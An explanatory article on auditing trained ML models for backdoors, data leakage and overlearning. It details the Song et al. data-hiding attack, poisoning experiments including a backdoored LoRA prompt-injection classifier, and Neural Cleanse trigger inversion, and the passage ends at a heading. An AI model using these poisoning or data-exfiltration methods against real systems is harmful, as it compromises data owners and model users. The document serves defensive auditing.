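# Testing trained machine learning models for backdoors, data leakage and overlearning

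## What test accuracy does not show about a trained model

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer sets using examples. In supervised learning, the most common kind, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, with a label, the answer the model should give. The training algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the model's answers get further from the labels) and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. It repeats this until further passes over the data stop improving the model. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes.

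A model can classify its training examples correctly by memorizing them, so its accuracy on those examples is a poor guide to its quality. Developers therefore hold back part of the data, the test set, and score the finished model on it. Test accuracy is the fraction of test inputs the model classifies correctly. A large gap between training accuracy and test accuracy is the usual sign of overfitting, where the model has fitted peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. A model with high test accuracy and a small gap normally passes.

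Test accuracy is a good measure of how often a model's answers match the labels on inputs like those in the test sample. If a model gets 90% of 10,000 randomly chosen test inputs right, its accuracy on similar inputs is very probably within about 0.6 percentage points of that. But inputs that hardly ever occur have little effect on the figure, and it does not measure how the model computes its answers.

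Test accuracy shows little about how a model handles rare inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it as accurate as promised. But the firm has built it so that a tiny change to an application, such as in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval, and it sells that knowledge to customers. If one honest application in a million happened to contain the altered digits, a test set of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including at least one, and a single such application would change the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

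The firm's trick is an example of a hidden property, which is something true of a trained model that its accuracy on the intended task does not show. An audit is a planned set of tests for measuring one or more hidden properties and reporting the results with their uncertainty.

### Spare capacity

A model can store much beyond its task only if it has spare capacity, and it usually does. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels of standard image classifiers with random ones, and the networks still fitted them. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories, a network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy on random labels and 9.78% test accuracy, about what guessing among ten classes gives. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100%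 in training and 85.75% on the test set. So a network that does its job reasonably well also has the capacity to store an arbitrary label for every image it trains on. Why such networks generalise on real data is still an open question, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats it as one, but an auditor only needs to know that the capacity exists.

Two estimates of how much data a model can memorize differ more than fourfold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-type language models on random data and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement on another family of models and got about 0.8. Neither figure can be assumed to hold for a different model without measuring it. Even at the lower figure, a model with a billion parameters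 could store about 100 megabytes of arbitrary data.

### The 2017 memorisation demonstration

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) shows how an attacker can use a model's spare capacity to steal its training data. The attacker writes training code that other people use, for example as the developer of a software library or a seller on an algorithm marketplace. The code runs on a secure machine and cannot send anything out, and the attacker never sees the data or the training run. Only the finished model leaves the machine, after the data's owner has checked its test accuracy. In the hardest version of the attack, the attacker can only submit inputs to the model and read the class it predicts for each.

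The attack changes just one component, data augmentation, a routine step in which software adds extra training examples such as mirrored copies of photographs. It runs as follows:

1. The code converts part of the private training data into a string of bits.
2. It generates artificial images by a fixed recipe that the thief can repeat later. In a recipe that worked well, every pixel is zero except one, which holds a pseudorandom value.
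3. It labels each artificial image according to the secret. In a two-class gender classifier, "male" might stand for 0 and "female" for 1, so each image carries one bit.
4. The ordinary training algorithm, unmodified, trains the model on the real and artificial images together.
5. The thief regenerates the artificial images, submits them to the released model, and reads the answers as bits.

The labels in step 3 are determined by the secret and are unrelated to anything visible in the images, so the model can get them right only by memorising them, as with Zhang's random labels. Here, however, the same model must also perform its intended task.

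Song and colleagues hid training photographs in several models with little loss of test accuracy. One was a gender classifier with 460,000 parameters, trained on about 57,000 photographs from a face collection called FaceScrub. Trained normally, it reached 97.44% test accuracy. To hide faces in it, they added artificial images to the training data and used each image's label to store one bit. They stored each pixel's brightness in four bits, so a greyscale face of 50 by 50 pixels took 10,000 artificial images, and 17 faces took 170,000, three times the number of real photographs. Test accuracy fell to 96.94%, or about 96 extra mistakes on a test set of roughly 19,000 photographs, and the owner has no normally trained version to compare against. The 17 recovered faces were recognisable, with an average error of 11.4 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The hidden data amounted to 0.37 bits per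 parameter, which is small compared with either of the capacity estimates above.

Hiding data in a model can lower its accuracy. A face recognition model that had to tell 530 people apart fell from 90.08% to 86.36% accuracy when it also had to memorise 110,000 artificial images, and an owner who knew roughly what accuracy to expect might have become suspicious. A thief who can read the model's parameters can avoid this loss. Song and colleagues wrote compressed, encrypted text into the low-order digits of a newsgroup classifier's parameters and recovered 70% of its training documents, while accuracy went from 80.58% to 80.60%.

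### The 2018 argument and "least privilege"

*What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?* (Shmatikov and Song, 2018) argues that good test accuracy is weak evidence about what a model has learned beyond its task. Developers judge models by test accuracy, which measures whether a model has learned its task. But modern models have far more capacity than their tasks require, and training uses some of the excess, with or without an attacker. Shmatikov and Song wrote that there was "no way to measure what an ML model has learned" from its training data.

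Taken literally, that claim was a little too strong, because Shmatikov and other researchers had already shown how to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. But nobody had a measure of everything a model had learned, and nobody has one now. Research since then has focused on specific kinds of unintended learning. It includes a Cornell project funded from 2019 to 2022 by the National Science Foundation's *Detecting and Mitigating Unintended Learning* award.

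One proposed remedy is to apply the principle of least privilege from computer security, which says that a program should get only the access it needs to do its work. Similarly, a model should capture only as much about its training data as its task requires. Song and colleagues had already called for this in 2017, but left open how to define the principle formally, train models that satisfy it and certify them. The principle may not be fully achievable, since *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) argues that any internal representation useful for a task also lets someone infer some attribute beyond that task.

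### Backdoors, leakage and overlearning

*What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, a companion article for general readers from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, raises three questions about a model: whether it has hidden backdoor functionality, whether it memorises and leaks its training data, and whether it has learned privacy-violating features unrelated to its task.

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. In the bank's case the trigger is the altered digits in the loan amount. Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data to change what the model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that the attacker must put the trigger pattern into training examples and later into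 the input when the model is used. An attacker who controls the training code can also install a backdoor.

Training data can leak without any such preparation. Princeton CITP gives the example of a classifier that researchers built from a patient study and that doctors use for predictive health care. An outsider who queries it may be able to tell whether a certain patient took part in the study. If the study recruited people with one disease, learning that the patient took part also reveals their diagnosis. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, while extraction means getting the model to output the data itself. Memorisation causes both kinds of leak. It happens in honest training too, although in the 2017 demonstration an attacker arranged it.

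Overlearning means learning to recognise sensitive attributes that are not part of the training objective. A network that reads chest X-rays turns each image into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before giving its answer, and this representation can contain more than signs of disease. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, recovered patients' sex and race from such representations using a probe, a small classifier trained to test what information representations contain. This is a by-product of ordinary learning, because features that help to describe an image in general also describe the person in it. It can happen without anyone planting it or any individual record leaking.

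Because the causes differ, carefully controlling who supplies the data and code greatly reduces the risk of backdoors, but it does not stop a model that nobody has tampered with from memorising patients' records or learning features that reveal their race.

### Tests as attacks, and the access they need

Nobody can tell that a model contains a stolen image of a face by looking at its 460,000 parameters. Hidden properties have to be actively exposed, so most tests are attacks that the defender runs first. The tester searches for a backdoor trigger, tries to identify training records, or trains a probe.

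The tests a tester can run depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs, which may be just the predicted class or a probability for every class. White-box access also lets the tester read the model's weights and internal values. NIST's definition of "white-box" requires that an attacker also know the training data and settings, and NIST calls everything between black-box and white-box "grey-box". Few real attackers know as much as NIST's white-box attacker, but according to NIST, the main reason for analysing such attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

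The result of a privacy test can depend on which parts of the model the tester can access. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, ran membership inference on an image classifier whose main component was trained on unlabelled pictures. An attack on that component's internal output revealed about three times as much as a standard attack on the classifier's final answers.

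### Error rates and ROC-AUC

Most of these tests produce a score, and the tester chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a detection. In a made-up membership test on ten records, the five that were in the training data (members) score 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and the five that were not (non-members) score 0.75, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The true positive rate is the share of real cases, here members, that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of the other cases, here non-members, that it flags.

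| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.78 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, summarizes the test's performance without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The ten records, five members and five non-members, form 25 pairs of a member and a non-member. The member scores higher in 20 of them, so ROC-AUC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.0.

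On this scale, the X-ray probes of Kim and colleagues scored 0.942 for sex and an average of 0.83 for race. Removing the part of the representation from which a simple linear formula could predict sex lowered the ROC-AUC for medical findings by less than 0.001, and doing the same for race lowered it by 0.0015. The representations therefore contained information about sex and race, but the predictions barely depended on it. However, these results are averages over six models, of which only one was trained on X-rays with disease labels and four were trained on everyday images. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* gives a reason for caution, because it reports that race and sex could be predicted less accurately from networks trained only to detect disease than from networks trained to recognise those characteristics, with ROC-AUC lower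 by about 0.07 to 0.17.

A test with a respectable ROC-AUC can still be useless when real cases are rare. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 were in the training data, the invented test at threshold 0.60 correctly flags 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1,980 of the other 9,900, so 97% of its flags are false. Privacy researchers therefore often report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

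An attack's success rate at identifying training examples can also mislead if it is averaged over the whole training set. At a 0.1% false positive rate, a strong attack on CIFAR-10 models identified 4% of training images overall. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 trained models to work out the rate for each image separately, and for the most exposed image it was 99.9%.

### What a failed attack leaves open

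Recovering one face from a model's training data proves that the model leaks. An attack with probabilistic results proves that a problem exists only if it produces more detections than its false positive rate would explain. A failed attack proves much less, because it shows only that this attack did not work with the access and effort used.

*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) distinguishes between lower and upper bounds on leakage. An attack sets a lower bound by showing that the model leaks at least a certain amount, and a better attack can later show that it leaks more. An upper bound requires a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the result of training.

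Evaluations often underestimate how much a model leaks about its training data. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five methods for protecting training data and found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by an order of magnitude. One method, HAMP, scrambles the confidence values a model outputs. The standard attack relies on those values and identified only 2.1% of the training images at a 0.1% false positive rate. An attack that instead checked whether the model correctly classified 18 shifted and mirrored copies of an image identified almost three times as many. Another method, DFKD, trains the released model only on artificial images. It had appeared to be one of the most private of the five, but Aerni and colleagues identified 72.2% of the training images they had deliberately mislabelled to stand in for the most exposed records.

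Testing may be unable to show that a model has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient black-box test will find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. For certain simple types of network, they also proved that even a tester with all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell the backdoored network from a clean one. In that case, the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

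*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this does not extend to backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned data. To acquire such a backdoor, a model must learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from labelled examples. A defender with white-box access and equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. This helps someone who has already caught a backdoor firing many times and kept the inputs, but an auditor examining a new model usually has no such examples.

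## Measuring how much poisoned data a training pipeline can withstand

An auditor can measure how easily an attacker could plant a backdoor, even without ever having seen one triggered. Many models learn from data that strangers supply, collected through web scraping or crowdsourcing. To poison this data, an attacker has to create accounts, get past moderators and stay within any quota on contributions, so an attack is harder to carry out if it needs more examples. The share of the data an attacker would have to control is therefore a useful measurement.

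*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) proposes a way to estimate what share of poisoned data a training pipeline can withstand, before anyone knows which attack to expect. The developer deliberately poisons copies of the training data and trains trial models on them. The result describes the pipeline, meaning the data, model type and settings that produce the finished model. Finding out whether a particular model already has a backdoor requires scanning the finished model. The method also assumes that the attacker controls only some of the data, so it does not cover someone who tampers with the training code or supplies a backdoored pre-trained model.

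### The poisoning curve and the resistance point

For any one backdoor, the measurement runs as follows:

1. Choose a trigger and a target label, the answer the backdoor should produce.
2. Add the trigger to a small share of the training examples and change their labels to the target.
3. Train a model on this data with the usual settings.
4. Add the trigger to every input in a validation set (held-back data for comparing settings, separate from the test set) and record the attack success rate, the share of these inputs that get the target label.
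5. Repeat with other shares of poisoned data.

The poisoning curve plots attack success against the share of training data that is poisoned. It typically stays flat at first, climbs steeply and then levels off. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define the resistance point as the curve's inflection point, the share at which the climb starts to slow. An inflection point is hard to locate from a few noisy measurements, so they also suggest approximating it as the share at which attack success is halfway between its minimum and maximum.

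The printed formula for the shortcut needs a correction. It sets the halfway level at 0.5 × (A₁ − A₀), where A₁ is attack success with all the training data poisoned and A₀ is attack success with none poisoned. The halfway level should be the midpoint, 0.5 × (A₁ + A₀), which the printed formula matches only if A₀ is zero. Suppose a clean two-class model already gives the target label to half of the triggered inputs, so that attack success runs from 50% to 100%. The printed formula gives 25%, which is below the start of the curve, while the midpoint is 75%. A tester can largely avoid the problem by leaving out validation inputs whose correct label is already the target, because A₀ is then near zero for a reasonably accurate clean model.

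At the resistance point, the backdoor already works about half as well as it ever will, so that amount of poisoned data is not safe. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count an attack as successful if it works at any non-trivial rate, because even occasional misbehaviour can do harm in a self-driving car. Curves also differ in height. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the same attack succeeded almost every time on film reviews with 1–2% of the data poisoned, but only about 60% of the time on a hate-speech dataset with 10% poisoned. An audit should therefore report the whole curve along with the resistance point.

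### The primitive sub-task

Because no engineer can draw a curve for every possible backdoor, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure a single artificial one, the primitive sub-task, which they designed to be very easy to learn. Their software treats each input as a row of numbers, picks a random stretch covering 5% of it and overwrites that stretch with a fixed random pattern. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, so the pattern replaces about 154 of them. In text, it fills the stretch with a placeholder from the model's vocabulary that ordinary writing never contains.

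The tester first tries the pattern on a model trained without it, because a random pattern can happen to resemble one of the classes or match a backdoor already in the data. If this model already tends to give the target label when the pattern is present, the tester generates a new pattern. Existing backdoors that don't match the pattern don't disturb the measurement, because a model can learn several backdoors at once.

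Real attackers usually have additional goals, such as a trigger too small to notice, poisoned examples whose labels look right, or a backdoor with complicated behaviour. Each of these makes the pattern harder to learn, so the attack needs more poisoned examples. The primitive sub-task has no such constraints, so its resistance point should be lower than that of any realistic backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat this point as an empirical lower bound on how much poison an attacker needs.

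An attacker could get below this bound by using a trigger that covers more than 5% of the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call such attacks pointless. An adversarial patch, a pattern computed to fool an unpoisoned model, covers 2–10% of an image and causes the same kind of error. Someone who can alter that much of the input when the model is in use has no reason to also poison its training data.

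### How far the lower bound holds

The argument that a backdoor with a large trigger is pointless holds only if the attacker can make a working patch. That usually requires access to the model, or to a similar one whose patches also work on it, while poisoning requires neither. If a model is hard to query or imitate, such a backdoor could still be worth planting.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in linear models and simple neural networks, even if the attacker sees none of the training data. In the experiments, one example (0.002% of the training images) was enough on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. But the trigger was about four times as large as the largest normal image, measured by the length of the vector of pixel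 values, so a triggered input could hardly pass for a photograph. This attack fits the "pointless" category fairly well. The spam-detection result is harder to dismiss because neither the poisoned example nor the trigger was larger than the normal data, which makes a 5% pattern a doubtful lower bound for simple models trained on tables of numbers.

The primitive sub-task picks the examples to poison at random, but attackers can also choose them. *Diversity Matters* (2026) describes an attacker who chooses them using a publicly available image model, knowing nothing about the victim's model or training settings. A careful choice might lower the resistance point of a large pattern too, and an auditor can check this by repeating the measurement with chosen examples.

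Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude several other attacks from their claim. They leave out triggers that an attacker derives from the trained model, and "natural" backdoors, where an ordinary object in the training photographs, such as a tennis ball, already pushes the model towards one class. They also leave out attacks on a single input, which can need only one poisoned example but do not generalise to other inputs. They do discuss one attack designed to need few examples, which assumes access to at least a quarter of the training data. It used 0.08% of a two-class dataset drawn from CIFAR-10, more than ten times the share that the primitive sub-task needed on the full dataset.

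*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) offers a guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit. The method bounds the parameter values that training could reach under a given amount of poisoning, then uses those bounds to calculate an upper bound on backdoor success. The resistance point is weaker evidence than this guarantee, but a developer can get it with an ordinary training pipeline.

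### Searching for settings that resist poisoning

Measuring the resistance point is also a first step towards raising it. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the batch size (how many examples each update uses) and the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). Developers already try many combinations to find one that produces an accurate model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add resistance as a second goal of this search. They also include some forms of regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) that take little computation, such as label noise, which randomly changes some training labels. Poisoned examples are a small, unusual group within the data, so settings that stop a model from fitting small groups should also make backdoors harder to learn.

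The method has four stages:

1. **Ordinary search.** The developer looks for hyperparameters that give high accuracy, or takes them from earlier work. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 99 models for this.
2. **First audit.** With those settings fixed, the developer measures the resistance point of the primitive sub-task. This took 27 models, with poisoned shares rising from 0.001% to 1%.
3. **Joint search.** The developer poisons the training data at twice the resistance point and searches for settings that keep accuracy high and attack success low. This took 360 models. Below the resistance point the search would be trivial, because the model would not learn the backdoor anyway, and far above it only settings that ruin accuracy would help.
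4. **Second audit.** The developer measures the resistance point again with the new settings, using another 27 models and the test set. Fresh models matter here, since the best of 360 results is likely to owe something to luck.

Some search tools can pursue two goals at once and return a set of best compromises, from which the developer picks one. Others accept only a single score. For those, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov combine the goals into a joint objective:

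score = α × (accuracy on normal inputs) − (1 − α) × (attack success on the primitive sub-task)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A developer willing to lose Δ points of accuracy to lower attack success by Δ* points sets α = Δ* / (Δ + Δ*). For example, accepting a 3-point loss to lower attack success by 100 points gives α = 100/103, or about 0.971 (the paper prints 0.967). At that weight, one point of accuracy counts as much as about 33 points of attack success.

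In a hypothetical comparison, a model with 89% accuracy and 100% attack success scores 83.5, while a model with 87% accuracy and no attack success scores 84.5, so the search selects the second. If the second model's accuracy were 85%, it would score 82.5 and the search would keep the vulnerable model, because a 4-point drop in accuracy is more than the developer agreed to accept.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and four other datasets

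With ordinary settings, a CIFAR-10 model learned the primitive sub-task from 0.006% of the training data, or 3 of 50,000 images. The joint search raised the resistance point to 0.032%, or 16 images, while accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5%. That drop means about 168 more mistakes on the 6,000 images that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used for testing.

They repeated the procedure on clothing images (FashionMNIST), celebrity photos labelled as smiling or not (CelebA-Smile), a large photo collection with 1,000 classes (ImageNet), and sentence pairs where the model decides whether one sentence implies the other (RTE).

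| Dataset | Resistance point | In training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 | 92.7% → 90.5% |
| CelebA-Smile | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 | 92.8% → 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 89.3% → 86.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 | 57.9% → 54.6% |
| RTE | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 | 70.2% → 68.9% |

The paper's running text gives 0.27% as FashionMNIST's starting point, but two of its tables have 0.035%.

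Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 to see whether these gains extended beyond an artificial pattern. They first modified the backdoors to need less poison than the published versions. One used a single altered pixel as its trigger. A clean-label attack added a faint pattern only to images that already had the target label, so no label looked wrong. In the composite attack, the pattern moved and changed size, and in the mixed-label attack, the target label depended on the image's true class.

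| Backdoor | Ordinary settings | Resistant settings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive sub-task | 0.006% | 0.032% | 5.3× |
| Clean label | 0.018% | 0.066% | 3.7× |
| Mixed labels | 0.053% | 0.143% | 2.7× |
| Single pixel | 0.194% | 0.588% | 3.0× |
| Composite | 0.256% | 0.776% | 3.0× |

All four had higher resistance points than the primitive sub-task, as the lower-bound argument predicts, but the clean-label attack came close, needing only 9 images. The method also raised resistance points less for the realistic backdoors than for the primitive sub-task, so a developer should expect roughly a threefold improvement on CIFAR-10, and 33 poisoned images are still few.

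### What resistance costs

Larger gains in resistance soon reduce accuracy too much. On CIFAR-10, raising the primitive sub-task's resistance point about ninefold, to 0.056%, cut accuracy to 74.5%. Raising it 104-fold, to 0.624%, cut accuracy to 46.9%, which is too low for most purposes. If an attacker could plausibly control 1% of the data, changing hyperparameters will not protect against the easiest backdoors, and the developer would do better to limit contributions or add trusted sources.

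Settings that make a model ignore a few hundred poisoned examples can also make it ignore a few hundred honest examples from a rare class, because the two are hard for a learning algorithm to distinguish. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, and found that the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. The second audit should therefore report accuracy for each class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest collecting more balanced data or adding fairness as a third goal in the search.

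The four stages require training 513 models, about five times as many as the ordinary search alone. A CIFAR-10 model trained in 8–10 minutes, so the full procedure would take less than ten hours on the nine graphics processors the researchers used. An ImageNet model took 170 minutes, so the full procedure would take almost a week, and the researchers therefore stopped unpromising ImageNet runs early. A developer who only wants to know the current resistance point needs to train only the 27 models of the first audit.

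### Shares, counts and repeated runs

The five starting points in the dataset table range from 0.004% to 0.402% of the data, a hundredfold difference, but only from 3 to 51 examples. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but later work also suggests that the count matters. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that summarize computer code, using triggers such as a line of code that never runs. Twenty poisoned examples gave attack success above 80% in a training set of 300,000, and 20 were still enough to implant a backdoor in a set of 454,451. A later section covers related experiments on how many poisoned documents are needed to attack a language model. If the count matters more than the share, collecting ten times as much data does not make the attacker's job ten times harder, and an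 audit should report both the number and the percentage of poisoned examples.

The number of training runs at each poisoning level also matters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured a detailed poisoning curve for a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Lelle fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 546 examples to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a language model's instructions. The trigger, a short reference to a technical standard, made the model label an injection as harmless. In a first pass with one model per level, attack success was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25.

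Lelle then trained three models at every number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The sudden jump turned out to be a gradual but uneven rise. Average attack success was 31% with 15 poisoned examples, 56% with 19 and 79% with 21, then fell to 69% with 22 before reaching 94% with 24. At 22 examples, the standard deviation between seeds was about 22 percentage points. An auditor who trained only one model at each number could easily misplace the resistance point by several examples. That would be a serious error for CIFAR-10, where the whole improvement was from 3 images to 16.

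The resistance point also moved when Lelle changed the model. With 5 poisoned examples, attack success was 58% on the version with 7 billion parameters and zero on the one with 1.5 billion, so a developer who switches to a larger base model has to repeat the audit. Lelle was training LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a language model while its original weights stay fixed. At 25 poisoned examples, halving the adapter's rank, which controls its size, lowered average attack success from 100% to 53% and hardly affected accuracy. This supports the idea that changing ordinary settings can add some resistance with little loss of accuracy.

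### Attackers who choose their own settings

In federated learning, many devices each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a central server averages the results. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried their method in this setting, on CIFAR-10, the share of participants an attacker must control rose from 4% to 9%, and accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.4%. But they assumed that a malicious participant poisons its data and otherwise trains like everyone else.

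Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, object that real attackers would choose their own hyperparameters, since a malicious participant runs its own training. In one attack, using twice the honest participants' learning rate raised attack success by about 11 percentage points. The objection is weaker for ordinary centralised training, where a poisoner controls only the data.

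Good settings still helped against attackers who adapted. Lachnit and Karame searched for one configuration for the honest participants that would work against four recent attacks. With no other defence, it lowered average attack success against their strongest adaptive attacker by 31.3 points. Against A3FL, a particularly strong attack, it lowered success by only 10.3 points while the attack was under way. But it cut the time the backdoor stayed above 50% success afterwards by 98.6%, and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

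Batch size had opposite effects in the two later studies. Lachnit and Karame found that smaller batches for honest participants weakened most of the attacks they tried. Wang and colleagues found that smaller batches made code models more vulnerable. With 0.05% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate on one model was above 30% at a batch size of 1 and zero at larger sizes. This is probably because smaller batches in federated learning give honest participants more updates to outweigh the attacker's, while a batch size of 1 in centralised training gives each poisoned example its own update. A developer therefore needs to retest resistant settings before using them in a different kind of pipeline.

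## Testing a finished classifier for backdoors

Many organisations use models they did not train, such as a classifier downloaded from a public repository or bought from a contractor. They get the weights without the training data. They cannot measure a resistance point, because they have no training pipeline to poison and rerun, so they have to examine the finished model, usually with white-box access and a small set of clean example inputs.

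A tester can search for an input change that works like a trigger (trigger inversion), look for traces of a backdoor in the weights (weight analysis), or train a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones (a meta-classifier). All three approaches assume that the attacker hid the backdoor in the weights, but an attacker can also build one into the network's structure, for example with a malicious version of a standard component. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider structural changes easier to find than backdoors in the weights, because a tester can compare the structure with the published design it is supposed to follow.

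### Trigger inversion with Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is a trigger inversion method for image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a "shortcut" from an image's true label to the attacker's, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) puts it. Getting a clean traffic-sign classifier to label every sign "speed limit" normally takes a large change to the images, but a small sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor with "speed limit" as its target label. For each label, Neural Cleanse therefore finds the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to images of all other classes. It then checks whether one label needs a much smaller change than the rest.

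The change consists of a pattern p, which is a set of pixel colours, and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Applied to an image x, they give a new image:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For a target label t, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

(average loss on the changed images when t counts as the right answer) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

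The loss falls as the model becomes more confident in t, and the second term penalises large masks. The search runs as follows:

1. Choose a label and start with an arbitrary mask and pattern.
2. Apply them to a batch of clean images from other classes and run the model.
3. Adjust the mask and pattern slightly to lower the total. This is the same kind of step that training uses, but the model's weights stay fixed.
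4. Repeat until the change reliably produces the target label, and record the size of the mask.
5. Do the same for every other label and compare the sizes.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a new backdoor attack and runs Neural Cleanse against it, with up to 300 steps per label and λ set to 0.02. The search stops early once the model's average confidence in the target reaches 99%, and there is a small added penalty for ragged masks. At this λ, a mask whose entries add up to 100 adds 2.0 to the total and one whose entries add up to 20 adds 0.4, while a prediction made with 99% confidence has a loss of only about 0.01.

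A scan that stops optimising too early can miss a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI model whose true target label had a very large mask after the first round of optimisation, and its mask stayed larger than those of many clean labels until the fifth. K-Arm deals with this by choosing which label to optimise next based on how small its mask is and how fast the mask is shrinking. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with methods that optimise every label fully.

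### Scoring the outlier

Suppose a classifier with ten labels needs masks of size 90, 95, 100, 102, 105, 98, 110, 97, 103 and 20. The last one looks suspicious, and Neural Cleanse measures how suspicious with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median:

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is 99. The ten distances from it are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 9, 11 and 79, so the MAD is 4. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, and gives 5.93. The last label therefore scores 79 / 5.93 = 13.3, far above the usual cut-off of 2. The label with a mask of 110 scores 1.9, but it would not be flagged even with a higher score, because only unusually small masks suggest a backdoor.

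With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the mask of 20 would score only about 2.9, because it would pull the mean down to 92 and raise the standard deviation to about 25. One extreme value barely changes the median or the MAD.

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) treats a score above 2 as 95% confidence that the model has a backdoor. This overstates the confidence, because the scan tests every label. If the mask sizes of a clean model were independent and normally distributed, each label would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the mean. The chance that at least one label does so is about 21% with ten labels and about 90% with 100. Consistent with this, *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) sometimes found very high false positive rates at this cut-off. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution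 of Neural Activations* (2023) uses a cut-off of 7 for a related detector. A tester who has some clean models of the same kind can scan those first and set the cut-off from their scores.

The score is useless for a classifier with two labels. The median mask size lies halfway between the two sizes, so both masks are equally far from it and always score 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of them is. The tester has to compare the mask sizes with those from other models instead.

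### Backdoors that Neural Cleanse misses

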